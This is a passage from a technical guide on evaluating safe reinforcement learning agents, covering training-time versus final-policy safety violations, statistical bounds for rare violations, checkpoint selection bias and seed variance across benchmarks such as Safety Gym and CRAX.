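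If the agent knows a safe policy in advance, it can run that policy without violating anything until it has measured the policy's cost well enough. For ten-step episodes, one constraint, a slack of 2, 100,000 training episodes and a 5% allowance for failure, the formula from the proof gives at most about 3,200 episodes for this measurement. Without a known safe policy, the training length that the proof requires grows with H⁴S²A/ϱ², where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. In the same setting, five states and two actions already give 125,000 episodes, before constants and logarithms. Both figures are worst-case bounds, and the phases may be much shorter in practice.

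Such an algorithm should get one score for the total violation and length of its estimation phase, and another for any later violations. If the guarantee holds, there should be none. Discarding the first 30% of a long run as burn-in could remove the whole estimation phase. The proof also assumes that the environment never changes and that the agent keeps a count of everything it has seen.

### When violations come back

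Many practical agents do not keep such a record, and a violation that disappeared early in training can return. In 2016, Lipton and colleagues called this reinforcement learning's "Sisyphean curse", after the king in Greek myth who had to push the same boulder uphill for ever. It affects agents that combine a neural network with a limited memory of past steps. As the agent learns to avoid a hazard, safe steps fill its memory and the old accidents drop out. The training data then has no examples to keep the estimated value of the dangerous action low, and updates made for other situations can raise it. The agent has the accident again and must relearn to avoid it. To prevent this, Lipton and colleagues trained a second network to recognise when a catastrophe was near and lowered the estimated value of those situations.

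The memory can be short compared with the run. In the 10-million-step experiments by Eckel and colleagues, it held 500,000 steps, so an accident dropped out after a further 5% of training. The Q-learning agent on the cliff grid can't forget in this way, because it stores a separate estimate for each move and changes that estimate only when it makes the move.

In one of Eckel and colleagues' tasks, a robot hopping under a speed limit, SAC-Lag's EMCC rose from 0.61 in the first third of training to 0.94 in the second and 0.97 in the last, while CPO's fell from 0.79 to 0.31 and then 0.18. Forgetting may have played a part, but a simpler and likely explanation is that the agent learned that hopping too fast earns more reward, since SAC-Lag's final policy earned more than twice as much as CPO's. SAC-Lag's worst violations came late, so an evaluator would have been wrong to assume that they belonged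 to the early phase.

An evaluator can check whether a late violation is a relapse by replaying it with older checkpoints. If the policy from block 6 avoids the hazard and the policy from block 9 doesn't, the agent has lost something it had learned. If no earlier policy avoids it, the agent may never have learned about the hazard. The evaluator can also count how many times the cost rises over the limit after staying within it for, say, three blocks. Run C never stays within the limit that long, so its violations count as oscillation, not relapse.

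Relapses may also become harder to correct as training goes on. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) cites recent continual learning research which found that an agent's ability to adapt can decline over long training. A recovery late in a run could then take longer than the original learning did, so evaluators should time each recovery separately.

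### Counting from each change in the environment

Violations can also return because the environment has changed. A robot that carries a heavier load or drives on a wet floor may have to learn again how to act safely, even though it has forgotten nothing. Tomashevskiy argues that safety then depends on whether the agent can adapt as fast as its surroundings change. Tomashevskiy's method forecasts how much conditions will soon shift and compares this with the largest shifts from which the agent has recovered. If the forecast shift is larger, the method adds a penalty for risky actions to the reward, tightens the safety threshold and replaces actions that look too dangerous.

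Tomashevskiy tested it on a simulated car that merges onto a motorway while the density, speed and aggressiveness of the traffic change. Each run lasted 20,000 steps, with ten random seeds. The first score is the share of unsafe steps in the first 1,000 steps after each change in traffic, and the second is the share between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after it. The third is the highest violation rate in any 1,000-step window of the run.

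| Method | First 1,000 steps after a change | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a change | Worst 1,000-step window |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.9% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| Reward penalty only | 5.6% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Replacing dangerous actions only | 5.1% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Both | 4.4% | 4.0% | 5.4% |

Measuring time from each change is a good idea, but the windows are too long for this experiment. In the main test the traffic had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so a 1,000-step window contained about 500 further changes. That probably explains why the car without a safety mechanism was unsafe about equally often in the early and late windows. Even in the slowest setting tested, the traffic changed about once every 100 steps, or ten times per window. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that these scores do not measure recovery from an isolated change. They do suggest that the mechanisms reduced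 violations overall, although the paper has no complete analysis of how well the car still did its task.

To measure recovery, the evaluator needs windows shorter than the usual gap between environment changes. The evaluator can then treat each change as the start of a new early phase. Suppose run A continues for ten more blocks, and the environment changes after blocks 10 and 15.

| Phase | Mean episode cost, block by block | Blocks before the cost returns to the limit | Summed excess over the limit |
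|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 200, 100, 50, 20, then 10 six times | 3 | 275 |
| From the first change | 120, 40, 10, 10, 10 | 2 | 110 |
| From the second change | 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 1 | 35 |

A 30% burn-in would discard the first six blocks and leave three violating blocks among the remaining 14, which would suggest that the agent never fully learned to be safe. Counting from each change shows that the agent recovers faster every time. The evaluator should also record any change that comes before the agent has recovered from the previous one, because otherwise a short phase that ends over the limit would look like a quick recovery.

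The timing of changes should come from the environment, for example from a record of load or traffic density. If the evaluator infers a change from a rise in violations, every relapse can be mistaken for a new environment, and the agent gets a new early phase each time it fails. Some changes, such as slow tyre wear, have no clear starting point. A rolling window suits these better because it shows whether the agent keeps up with the change without needing a start time.

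## Testing the learned policy by itself

All the scores so far come from episodes in which the agent was still learning. To find out how safe the finished policy is, the evaluator has to test it separately.

1. Stop all learning. This means freezing the policy and anything else that changes with experience, such as the running averages that many training programs use to rescale the agent's observations.
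2. Choose the policy to test, and record the choice before any test episode runs.
3. Run fresh episodes, which played no part in training the policy or choosing it.
4. Report the violation rate together with the number of episodes and the uncertainty.

If a share p of n test episodes contains a violation, the usual 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a rate near 50%, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, gives this interval as ±16.3 percentage points with 36 test samples, ±9.8 with 100 and ±4.4 with 500. For rarer events, the interval is narrower in points but wider relative to the rate. With 500 episodes and a violation rate of 2%, it is ±1.2 points, more than half the rate.

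If the limit applies to the average cost, the evaluator reports the mean episode cost with an interval of ±1.96 standard deviations divided by √n, where n is the number of test episodes. *CRAX* uses 128 test episodes. With a standard deviation of 25, the interval is ±4.3, so a policy with a measured mean of 22 may have a true mean above a limit of 25.

### Why late training episodes are no substitute

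The last training episodes are a poor substitute for a separate test, though using them would save time. They include exploratory noise, which caused every fall on the cliff grid by an agent that never fell without it. They also come from several policies. In run C, the mean cost over the last two blocks is 25, but the final policy has a cost of 50. A longer window makes the average more precise, but it also includes more policies that nobody will use.

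Late training episodes can also make a policy look safer than it is because the agent has already learned from them. Suppose a risky shortcut happens to cause no accidents in the last batch of episodes. The next update then produces a policy that takes the shortcut more often than the one that generated those episodes.

Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same problem for return. They trained agents on seven simulated control tasks with 30 random seeds per task, and measured the return of every policy produced during training over 500 separate episodes. Choosing the policy with the best average over the last 50 training episodes was little better than taking the final policy. They explain that estimates from training data may share the bias of updates made with that data. They did not measure cost, but an average over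 several past policies is just as misleading for cost as for return.

### Randomness on or off

The test should use the same randomness as deployment. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that real applications often need a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, for reliability, safety and traceability. Their method adds noise during training and removes it afterwards. One version adds new noise to the action at every step, and the other adds noise to the policy's parameters, the numbers that define it, once at the start of each episode.

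During training, the cost limit applies to the noisy policy, and the cost may change when the noise stops. Montenegro and colleagues assume that changing the parameters changes the expected cost by at most a fixed multiple L of the size of the change. For noise on the parameters, it follows that

$$\left|J_{\text{with noise}} - J_{\text{without noise}}\right| \le L\,\sigma\sqrt{m}$$

where m is the number of parameters and σ is the typical size of the noise on each. For example, with L = 10, 100 parameters and σ = 0.1, the two costs can differ by up to 10. A policy with a cost of 20 during training could then have a cost of 30 without noise, which is over a limit of 25. With noise on the actions, the differences can add up over every step, so the corresponding bound grows with the length of the episode.

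Under this and other assumptions, Montenegro and colleagues prove that the final policy, with its noise switched off, converges to the best deterministic policy that meets the limits. Developers can also train against a slightly stricter limit to leave a margin for error.

The assumption fails when a small change in the policy reverses a decision. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route with an expected cost of 50 or a long route with a cost of 0, and the short route earns more reward. Under a limit of 25, the best policy takes the short route half the time. If training ends with a policy that takes it 51% of the time, the expected cost is 25.5, just over the limit. With the randomness removed, the robot always takes the more likely route, and the cost jumps to 50. At 49%, removing the randomness would lower the cost from 24.5 to 0, but the robot would earn less reward. Only a random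 policy earns the most reward the limit allows here, so a developer may have good reason to keep the randomness.

The test should also use the same safety filters as deployment, if any. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated drone with a layer that replaces each unsafe action with the closest one that still leaves a backup controller able to bring the drone to safety. The drone was safe in all 10,000 test episodes with the layer on, but in none when they removed it after training. A test with a filter on therefore measures the policy and the filter together.

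### The last policy or a mixture

Some guarantees don't apply to the last policy that training produces. Müller and colleagues explain that the standard algorithms that put a price on cost have a guarantee only for the mixture policy, which picks one of the training policies at random. If $J_k$ is the expected cost of policy k and the agent makes a new pick for each episode, the mixture's expected cost is the average over all K policies:

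$$J_{\text{mix}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J_k \qquad\text{so}\qquad J_{\text{mix}} - d = \frac{R^{\text{weak}}_K}{K}$$

A bound on weak regret therefore bounds how far the mixture exceeds the limit, but not how far any single policy in the mixture, including the last one, exceeds it.

Run C's mixture meets the limit with a cost of 25, but the run's last policy has a cost of 50. Run A's last policy has a cost of 10, but its mixture has a cost of 43 because it still includes the dangerous policies from the first three blocks.

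A developer who deploys a mixture has to store every policy and draw a new one for each episode. If 100 robots each drew one policy from run C in the factory and kept it, about 50 would have a cost of 0 in every episode and the others a cost of 50. The fleet's average cost would meet the limit, but about half the robots would always exceed it.

The test should draw policies by the same rule as deployment. It also needs many episodes, or it may miss a rare bad policy. If one policy in 200 is disastrous, a test of 128 episodes has a 53% chance of never drawing it.

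A common default is to keep the last policy. According to Echevarrieta and colleagues, the widely used library Stable Baselines3 returns it unless the user sets up another way of choosing. A guarantee for the mixture does not cover this policy.

Some newer algorithms do have a guarantee for the last policy. Müller and colleagues prove one for environments with a finite number of states, if the algorithm can compute the expected reward and cost of each policy exactly. The proof by Montenegro and colleagues also covers continuous states and actions, but it assumes, roughly, that the learner can't get stuck far from the best policy. An evaluator can rarely check such an assumption for a neural network, so the last policy still has to be tested.

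### Which checkpoint

The developer can also choose one of the checkpoints saved during training. The table gives the expected episode cost of the policy chosen from each run in each of the three ways, assuming the evaluator knows every checkpoint's cost exactly.

| Run | Last policy | Mixture | Checkpoint with the lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 43 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 25 | 0 |

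Run C has the safest checkpoint but the least safe final policy. Choosing that checkpoint is legitimate if the developer will deploy it and its low cost is real.

Echevarrieta and colleagues also paused training regularly to run five extra episodes and kept the policy with the highest average return. This increased the resources needed for training by about 20%. The chosen policy beat the last one in about 66% of comparisons, and its advantage was greatest in runs where the return had dropped furthest from its peak. A policy chosen for return alone may be riskier, so a safety evaluator needs to consider safety cost as well.

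Rare violations are hard to measure with only a few test episodes. A checkpoint that violates in 10% of episodes has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of completing ten test episodes without a violation. Of 20 such checkpoints, about seven would look safe, and at least one almost certainly would. If the evaluator picks one of those and reports its ten clean episodes, the published violation rate is 0% even though the true rate is 10%.

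If some of the candidate checkpoints are safe, the problem is smaller but doesn't go away. Suppose ten of the 20 never violate and ten violate in 10% of episodes. On average, the ten safe ones and 3.5 of the others pass, so a random choice among those that pass is unsafe about a quarter of the time. A developer would more likely choose the one with the highest reward, which favours unsafe checkpoints that passed by luck if taking risks earns more reward.

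More test episodes make such luck less likely. For a 95% chance of catching all 20 checkpoints that each violate in 10% of episodes, the evaluator needs 57 episodes per checkpoint, or 1,140 in total. *What Broke & Why* recommends 500 samples for choosing a checkpoint and treats 36 as enough only for a rough idea.

*For SALE* (2023) judges each checkpoint by its worst result in a small number of episodes, because an average can hide instability. For example, nine episodes with a cost of 0 and one with a cost of 200 average 20, which is within a limit of 25 even though one episode far exceeds it. The evaluator can also stop testing a checkpoint as soon as one episode is worse than the worst episode of the best checkpoint so far. This rule is stricter than an average, but it misses violations that don't occur in the few episodes tested.

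Whatever rule is used to pick a checkpoint, the reported result needs to come from different episodes. Yun and colleagues test each method on 1,000 episodes for each of ten seeds, or 10,000 in total. If an evaluator picks a checkpoint using ten episodes and then tests it on 1,000 new ones, the checkpoint may still be a poor one, but a policy that violates in 10% of episodes will do so in about 100 of the test episodes. A poor choice of checkpoint can therefore make a learning method look worse than a better choice would, but lucky results in the ten selection episodes won't make it look safer.

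Research on language models supports this separation. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that testing a checkpoint on the same items used to choose it can overstate how much the choice helped, and recommends fixing the choice before an independent test. In *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), choosing the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark raised scores by nearly two points on average compared with using one fixed stopping point for all methods. The largest differences between methods remained under both rules, but several methods less than a point apart changed order. A paper that reports a safety score should therefore also state how the researchers chose the checkpoint.

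### What a clean test shows

When a test finds no violations, the formula for the interval gives 0% ± 0, which is obviously too confident. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be. If each episode has a probability p of a violation, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

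The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Test episodes, all without violations | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero. But a policy that commits a violation in one episode out of a hundred has a 28% chance of completing 128 episodes without one, so a test of that size with no violations can't rule out a 1% rate. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 episodes without a violation.

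The bound assumes that the test episodes are independent, resemble those the policy will face in use, and played no part in choosing the policy. An evaluator who tests 20 checkpoints for ten episodes each and keeps one with no violations can't apply the 26% bound, because at least one checkpoint was likely to have no violations by chance.

### What an eleventh seed could do

A random seed is the number that sets all the random choices in a training run, such as the network's starting values and the exploratory actions. Two runs with different seeds can produce very different policies, and testing one policy for longer gives no information about the other.

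Yun and colleagues' results show how large this effect can be. They tested several older methods on the drone, which must fly a vertical loop without going above a ceiling. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) was safe in 70.0% of its 10,000 episodes. Its interquartile mean, which leaves out roughly the best and worst quarters of the seeds, was 83.3%. Both figures are consistent with seven seeds being safe in every episode and three in none. Leaving out the two best and two worst seeds would then leave five safe seeds out of six, or 83.3%.

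SAC-Lag shows the same pattern on a task where a vehicle must stay in its lane. It was safe in 30.0% of episodes, with an interquartile mean of 16.7%, which fits policies from three seeds always being safe and those from the other seven never being safe.

If this reading is right, an evaluator who tested one of the seven safe CPO drones for 10,000 episodes would find no violations and report an upper bound of 0.03% on its violation rate. The next run of the same method would still have about a 30% chance of producing a drone that breaks the rule in every episode.

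Suppose instead that all ten seeds have no violations in the 10,000 episodes. The 0.03% bound then applies to the average violation rate of the ten policies. Each policy was tested for only 1,000 episodes, so its own bound is 0.3%. For an eleventh seed, the evidence is only ten clean runs, and by the same formula with n = 10, up to 26% of seeds could produce an unsafe policy. Running more episodes for each seed doesn't change this figure, and reducing it to 5% would take 59 clean seeds.

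The relevant bound depends on what the developer will do next. The number of test episodes matters most if the developer deploys one of the ten tested policies, but the number of seeds matters most if the developer retrains the agent at every new site, because each site gets a new seed.

Yun and colleagues prove that their safety layer keeps the drone safe whatever the learned policy proposes, a guarantee that testing different seeds can't provide. The proof holds for any seed, but it depends on an accurate model of how the drone moves. In the lane-keeping task, a method with a high fixed penalty for violations was also safe in all 10,000 episodes, but it had no proof of safety. On the drone, 99.9% of that method's episodes were safe.

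### Avoiding the hazard or never meeting it

A policy can have a low violation rate because it handles a hazard well or because it rarely meets one. Suppose two warehouse robots must keep their distance from people. The night robot meets a person on 5% of its trips and gets too close on 40% of those. The day robot meets a person on every trip and gets too close on 2% of them, so both robots have the same violation rate per trip.

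| | Trips with a person on the route | Violations when a person is there | Violations over all trips | Violations on the day shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night robot | 5% | 40% | 2% | 40% |
| Day robot | 100% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Two robots each commit a safety violation in 2% of their trips. If the owner moves the night robot to the day shift, its violation rate rises twentyfold because it meets the hazard more often, although its policy hasn't changed. The evaluator can help the owner predict this by reporting how often the agent meets the hazard and how often it fails when it does. Multiplying the two gives the overall rate, and the owner can replace the first number with one that fits a new setting.

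The definition of an encounter should depend on the situation, not on how the agent responds. Here an encounter is a trip with a person on the planned route. If it were any trip in which the robot comes within two metres of a person, trips where the robot avoided the person by turning into another aisle would not count, and a careful robot would be judged only on the few trips where it failed to keep its distance.

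Ordinary test episodes provide little evidence about rare encounters. In 128 trips, the night robot meets a person about six times. If it has no violations in those six encounters, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate per encounter is 39%. If it met a person on all 128 trips and again had no violations, the bound would be 2.3%.

An evaluator can therefore create encounters by placing a hazard on the agent's route or starting episodes close to one. Yun and colleagues build the hazard into their tasks. In the lane-keeping task, the target path swings 2.5 metres to either side, but the vehicle may go only 1.8 metres from the centre. The drone's target loop rises to 3.5 metres, above the 3-metre ceiling. An agent that follows the path closely thus reaches the edge of the safe region in every episode.

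They also tested how well backup controllers recover from states that the drone might reach while flying the loop. A hand-designed controller recovered safely from 60% of these states, and a controller trained with reinforcement learning recovered from 84%. Recovery was hardest from states near the ceiling, where the rates were only 35.5% and 69.3%.

Some failures in such tests are unavoidable. If a drone starts just below the ceiling and is climbing fast, no policy can stop it in time. A fair failure rate leaves out these starting states, which requires knowing where recovery is possible. Yun and colleagues calculated this numerically for the lane-keeping vehicle, whose state has only three variables. In the part they compared, their learned controller could recover from 98% of the recoverable states when it had longer to do so. The calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of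 variables grows. For larger systems, an evaluator can start two policies from the same states and compare them, because unavoidable failures affect both equally.

### Whether the agent still does the task

An agent can also avoid hazards by doing nothing useful. Placing hazards on the path the agent should follow doesn't always expose this, because an agent that ignores the path never reaches them. In the drone task, CPO's typical position error was 10.6 metres, on a loop with a radius of 1.5 metres. In some of its safe episodes, the drone probably flew nowhere near the loop.

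The test therefore needs to measure task performance as well as the violation rate. In its summary of results, *CRAX* counts a method as winning only if it earns the highest reward among those that stay within the cost limit. PPO-Lag met the limit on all 16 tasks at the two harder levels but won none of them. By contrast, in one navigation episode the CRPO algorithm steered around most of the hazards and still reached 31 goals, compared with 33 for an agent that ignored safety.

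Task scores are easier to interpret next to the score of a policy that makes no attempt at the task. In the lane-keeping test, a vehicle that stayed in the middle of the lane would be perfectly safe and have a typical sideways error of about 1.77 metres. A method called CBF-RL, which keeps a safety filter on during training and testing, was also safe in every episode, but its error of 1.75 metres was hardly better than that of ignoring the path. The high-penalty method had an error of 1.11 metres, and Yun and colleagues' method had 0.53. No safe policy could have zero error, because even a vehicle that followed the path exactly up to the 1.8-metre boundary would have an error of about 0.35 metres.

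In the drone task, a policy that hovered at the centre of the loop would never touch the ceiling and would have a position error of 1.5 metres. Two of the methods with a perfect safety record did worse, with errors of 1.99 and 3.71 metres. An evaluator can check whether a perfect safety record requires any skill by running a do-nothing policy through the same test.

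## Comparing algorithms when the scores disagree

Each algorithm gets at least three scores: the reward it earns, the safety violations of its final policy, and the safety violations it makes during training. The algorithm that does best on one score often does worse on another. In some published comparisons the disagreement reflects a real difference between the algorithms, and in others it comes from noise or from an agent that never learned the task.

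### Two penalty methods in Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues compared algorithms on Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated tasks. A point that turns and moves, a car and a four-legged robot called Doggo each have to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. Each pairing of robot and objective has an easier version and a harder one with more hazards. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so an agent can't memorise a safe route. Each robot had a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode, and every algorithm ran with three seeds per task.

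PPO and TRPO are standard learning methods that ignore cost, and PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag add an adjustable penalty for it. CPO calculates its penalty from scratch at each update. Ray and colleagues divided every result by PPO's on the same task, then averaged over all the tasks. To score the final policy's violation, they divided its cost above the limit by PPO's cost above the limit, so a value of 0.02 means an excess 2% as large as PPO's.

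| Algorithm | Return | Violation of the final policy | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

TRPO-Lag earned a 38% higher return than PPO-Lag and had safer final policies, but it took more unsafe steps while learning. The safety gaps are small, and smaller than the gap in return. If unconstrained PPO took 100 unsafe steps per episode both during and after training, the final policies would take about 26.4 with TRPO-Lag and 27.0 with PPO-Lag, and the averages over training would be 26.5 and 24.5.

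Ray and colleagues also give averages for each robot, and these show where the gap in cost rate comes from.

| Robot | Return: PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag | Cost rate: PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.348, 0.565 | 0.278, 0.274 |
| Car | 0.373, 0.374 | 0.238, 0.244 |
| Doggo | 0.000, 0.054 | 0.218, 0.277 |

On the point and car robots together, the cost rates are 0.258 for PPO-Lag and 0.259 for TRPO-Lag, so almost the whole gap comes from Doggo, where PPO-Lag's return is zero. Ray and colleagues report that the constrained algorithms struggled to learn safe walking with this robot. A robot that hardly moves meets few hazards, so PPO-Lag's low cost rate on Doggo probably reflects a failure to walk rather than careful exploration. Without Doggo, TRPO-Lag has the higher return and the safer final policy, and the two algorithms have almost the same training cost.

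### A rule that sometimes names no winner

Ray and colleagues rank every agent whose final policy exceeds the limit below every agent whose final policy meets it. Between two agents that meet it, and that trained for the same number of steps, $A_1$ beats $A_2$ if

$$J_r(A_1)\ge J_r(A_2)\ \text{and}\ \rho(A_1)<\rho(A_2), \quad\text{or}\quad J_r(A_1)>J_r(A_2)\ \text{and}\ \rho(A_1)\le\rho(A_2)$$

where $J_r$ is the return and ρ the cost rate. The winner must do at least as well on both and strictly better on one. For averages over many tasks, Ray and colleagues accept a violation that is zero "or within noise of zero".

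If 0.018 and 0.026 are close enough to zero, both Lagrangian methods comply and CPO does not. CPO therefore ranks below them, although it earned more than twice as much reward. The rule doesn't order the algorithms that fail, so it can't rank CPO above unconstrained PPO, which exceeded the limit by much more.

Over all 18 tasks, the rule gives no winner between TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag, because each leads on one score. Ray and colleagues also report these averages for smaller groups of tasks.

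| Tasks | Higher return | Lower cost rate | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | TRPO-Lag by 0.091 | PPO-Lag by 0.020 | None |
| Nine easier tasks | TRPO-Lag by 0.155 | PPO-Lag by 0.037 | None |
| Nine harder tasks | TRPO-Lag by 0.027 | PPO-Lag by 0.005 | None |
| Point robot | TRPO-Lag by 0.217 | TRPO-Lag by 0.004 | TRPO-Lag |
| Car robot | TRPO-Lag by 0.001 | PPO-Lag by 0.006 | None |
| Doggo robot | TRPO-Lag by 0.054 | PPO-Lag by 0.059 | None |
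| Recommended set of six | TRPO-Lag by 0.185 | TRPO-Lag by 0.001 | TRPO-Lag |

Ray and colleagues recommend the set of six tasks to researchers with little computing power. TRPO-Lag wins on those six because of a difference of 0.001 in cost rate, but no algorithm wins across all 18 tasks. On the car robot, PPO-Lag fails to win only because another algorithm's return is 0.001 higher.

Naming no winner is reasonable when one algorithm really does earn more reward and the other really does less harm, since the choice then depends on what the developer needs. But the rule treats a difference of 0.001 like a large one. If two algorithms were equal on both scores, and the noise in one score were independent of the noise in the other, each algorithm would lead on both scores a quarter of the time, so the rule would name a winner in half of all comparisons.

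Among the invented runs, only run A's last policy meets the limit, so the rule ranks run A first even though it has the highest cost rate. If training had stopped one block earlier, run C's last policy would also have met the limit, with a cost of 0. Run C's cost rate would have been 0.022, against 0.047 for run A, and the rule would have ranked run C first if its return was at least as high as run A's.

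### The fastest learner and the most violations

In *CRAX*, wins depend only on the reward and cost of the final policy, so violations during training don't affect the result. P3O, which raises its penalty on cost while the policy is over the cost limit, won 8 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty. FOCOPS, which restricts how far each update can move the policy, won 6. PPO-Lag won 2, but it met the cost limit on 96% of the 24 combinations, compared with 83% for FOCOPS and 71% for P3O.

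An appendix compares four of the methods during training, on the easiest level of all eight tasks. It measures violations with the cumulative violation score and learning speed with reward efficiency. Reward efficiency is a method's average return over all of training, divided by the best final return of any constrained method on that task. A method whose return rises linearly from zero to that best value over the whole of training scores 0.5. One that reaches it linearly in the first fifth of training and stays there scores 0.9.

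P3O had the highest average efficiency, 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lag and 0.48 for PPO-PID, a version of PPO-Lag with the damped penalty that Stooke and colleagues proposed. P3O learned faster than both on five of the eight tasks. According to *CRAX*, it also had the highest cumulative violation on every task except one, in which a robot circles inside a boundary. However, no method exceeded the limit on two of the other seven tasks, so P3O can have had the highest violation outright on at most five.

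The clearest case is Humanoid Velocity, in which a simulated walking robot must move forward without breaking a speed limit.

| Method | Final reward | Final cost (limit 25) | Exceeded the limit during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 2,443 | 12.0 | Yes |
| PPO-PID | 2,416 | 14.3 | Yes |
| P3O | 1,626 | 19.3 | Yes, by more than 25 on average |
| FOCOPS | 228 | 3.1 | No |

All four methods comply at the end of training, so a table of final results leaves out the violations the first three committed while learning. FOCOPS committed no violations but barely learned the task. Unconstrained PPO earned a reward of 5,376, with a cost of 1,153. Ranking by training score alone would favour an agent that did almost nothing, as with PPO-Lag on Doggo.

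PPO-PID and PPO-Lag have nearly the same final results here, but PPO-PID violated the limit less during training on every task where either method violated it. A developer who plans to train on hardware therefore has a reason to prefer PPO-PID that the final scores don't show.

Under a strict cost limit, a tiny difference in cost can also decide the winner. On the easiest Point Goal task, FOCOPS had a return of 37.2 and a cost of 25.1, while PPO-Lag had a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. PPO-Lag won because FOCOPS was 0.1 over the limit. In another *CRAX* experiment with the same settings but shorter training and only three seeds, FOCOPS had a cost of 24.8 and would have met the limit. Under Ray and colleagues' allowance for noise, both methods would comply, and FOCOPS would have the higher return.

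### Test and training costs side by side

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, report the share of unsafe steps in tests next to the share over all of training. They wanted final policies that never act unsafely, and accepted some violations along the way. They ran five safe learning methods on six tasks with five seeds each:

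- The Lagrangian method puts one adjustable penalty on cost.
- Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC) learns a separate penalty for each state.
- Safety Layer changes each risky action to the nearest one that a simple model predicts to be safe.
- Recovery RL hands control to a second policy when the predicted risk gets too high.
- Unrolling Safety Layer (USL), their own method, trains with a fixed penalty and then corrects each action in several small steps.

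The next table shows three of the tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, flying a drone along a path and making a four-legged robot run under a speed limit. Each cell gives the percentage of unsafe steps in tests, then in training.

| Method | Balancing a pole | Drone path | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| USL | 0.00, 1.77 | 0.17, 5.36 | 0.63, 0.63 |
| FAC | 0.02, 2.07 | 6.33, 11.92 | 1.07, 1.85 |
| Lagrangian | 0.03, 9.05 | 5.77, 12.18 | 27.17, 8.01 |
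| Recovery RL | 0.10, 16.63 | 6.22, 25.08 | 15.10, 8.25 |
| Safety Layer | 6.98, 18.27 | 18.79, 39.44 | 12.73, 8.00 |

The algorithms rank differently in tests than in training on four of the six tasks: the drone path, the speed limit, a navigation task from Safety Gym and a task in which a robot arm pushes a cube. Most of these differences in rank are within the noise. On the drone path, FAC ranks fourth in tests and second in training, but the test rates of the second, third and fourth methods lie between 5.77% and 6.33%, with intervals of 2 to 4 percentage points either way.

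On the pole task, both scores rank the methods in the same order, but a reader who saw only the test results would miss more here than on any other task. Four of the methods were unsafe on at most 0.10% of test steps, so they look interchangeable. During training, however, Recovery RL was unsafe more than nine times as often as USL, which would matter a great deal to someone training on a real cart and pole.

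On the speed-limit task, by contrast, averaging over training made the final policies of three methods look safer than they were. The Lagrangian method was unsafe on 27% of test steps but only 8% of training steps, and Recovery RL and Safety Layer were also less safe in tests than in training. The robot earns more reward by running faster, so these agents probably broke the limit more often as they learned to run.

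The two scores can also agree. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier comparison, tested five methods on two driving tasks, again with five seeds. The cost per episode and the cost rate ranked the methods in the same order on both tasks, apart from one tie. On the task that resembles MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the two papers' test costs for the four methods they share differ only by a constant factor. These costs probably come from the same runs, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate evidence about driving.

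The other task in the earlier paper has the same speed limit of 1.5 metres per second but uses a race car instead of a four-legged robot. With the race car, the Lagrangian method broke the limit on about 1.5% of steps and came second of five, but with the four-legged robot it came last. Changing the robot therefore affected this method's rank more than changing the score did.

Some differences between algorithms don't show in either score because the simulator leaves them out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to respect safety constraints in both training and use, so a full comparison needs both scores. The simulated car gets the exact positions and speeds of nearby vehicles from the simulator rather than from its own sensors, and an episode ends when the car collides. The collision counts therefore include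 no accidents caused by misread sensors, in training or in tests, and at most one collision per episode.

### How much the seeds matter

*CRAX* repeats every method 20 times on the easiest level of its eight tasks to measure how much results vary between seeds. The half-width of the 95% interval around the average final score is about 90% of that average with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five.

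If a method has an average cost of 20 over three seeds, an interval of ±40% runs from 12 to 28, which includes the limit of 25. With five seeds, the interval runs from 15.6 to 24.4, which would be just enough to show that the method complies. The percentages are averages over eight algorithms and over both reward and cost, so the interval for one method's cost may be much wider or narrower.

The benefit of extra seeds depends on the task. With ten seeds, the interval's half-width is about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest, where it stays near 30% even with 20 seeds because some runs never learn a useful policy. A few seeds can also give similar results by chance. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, so a narrow band on a plot of three runs doesn't prove that the result is stable.

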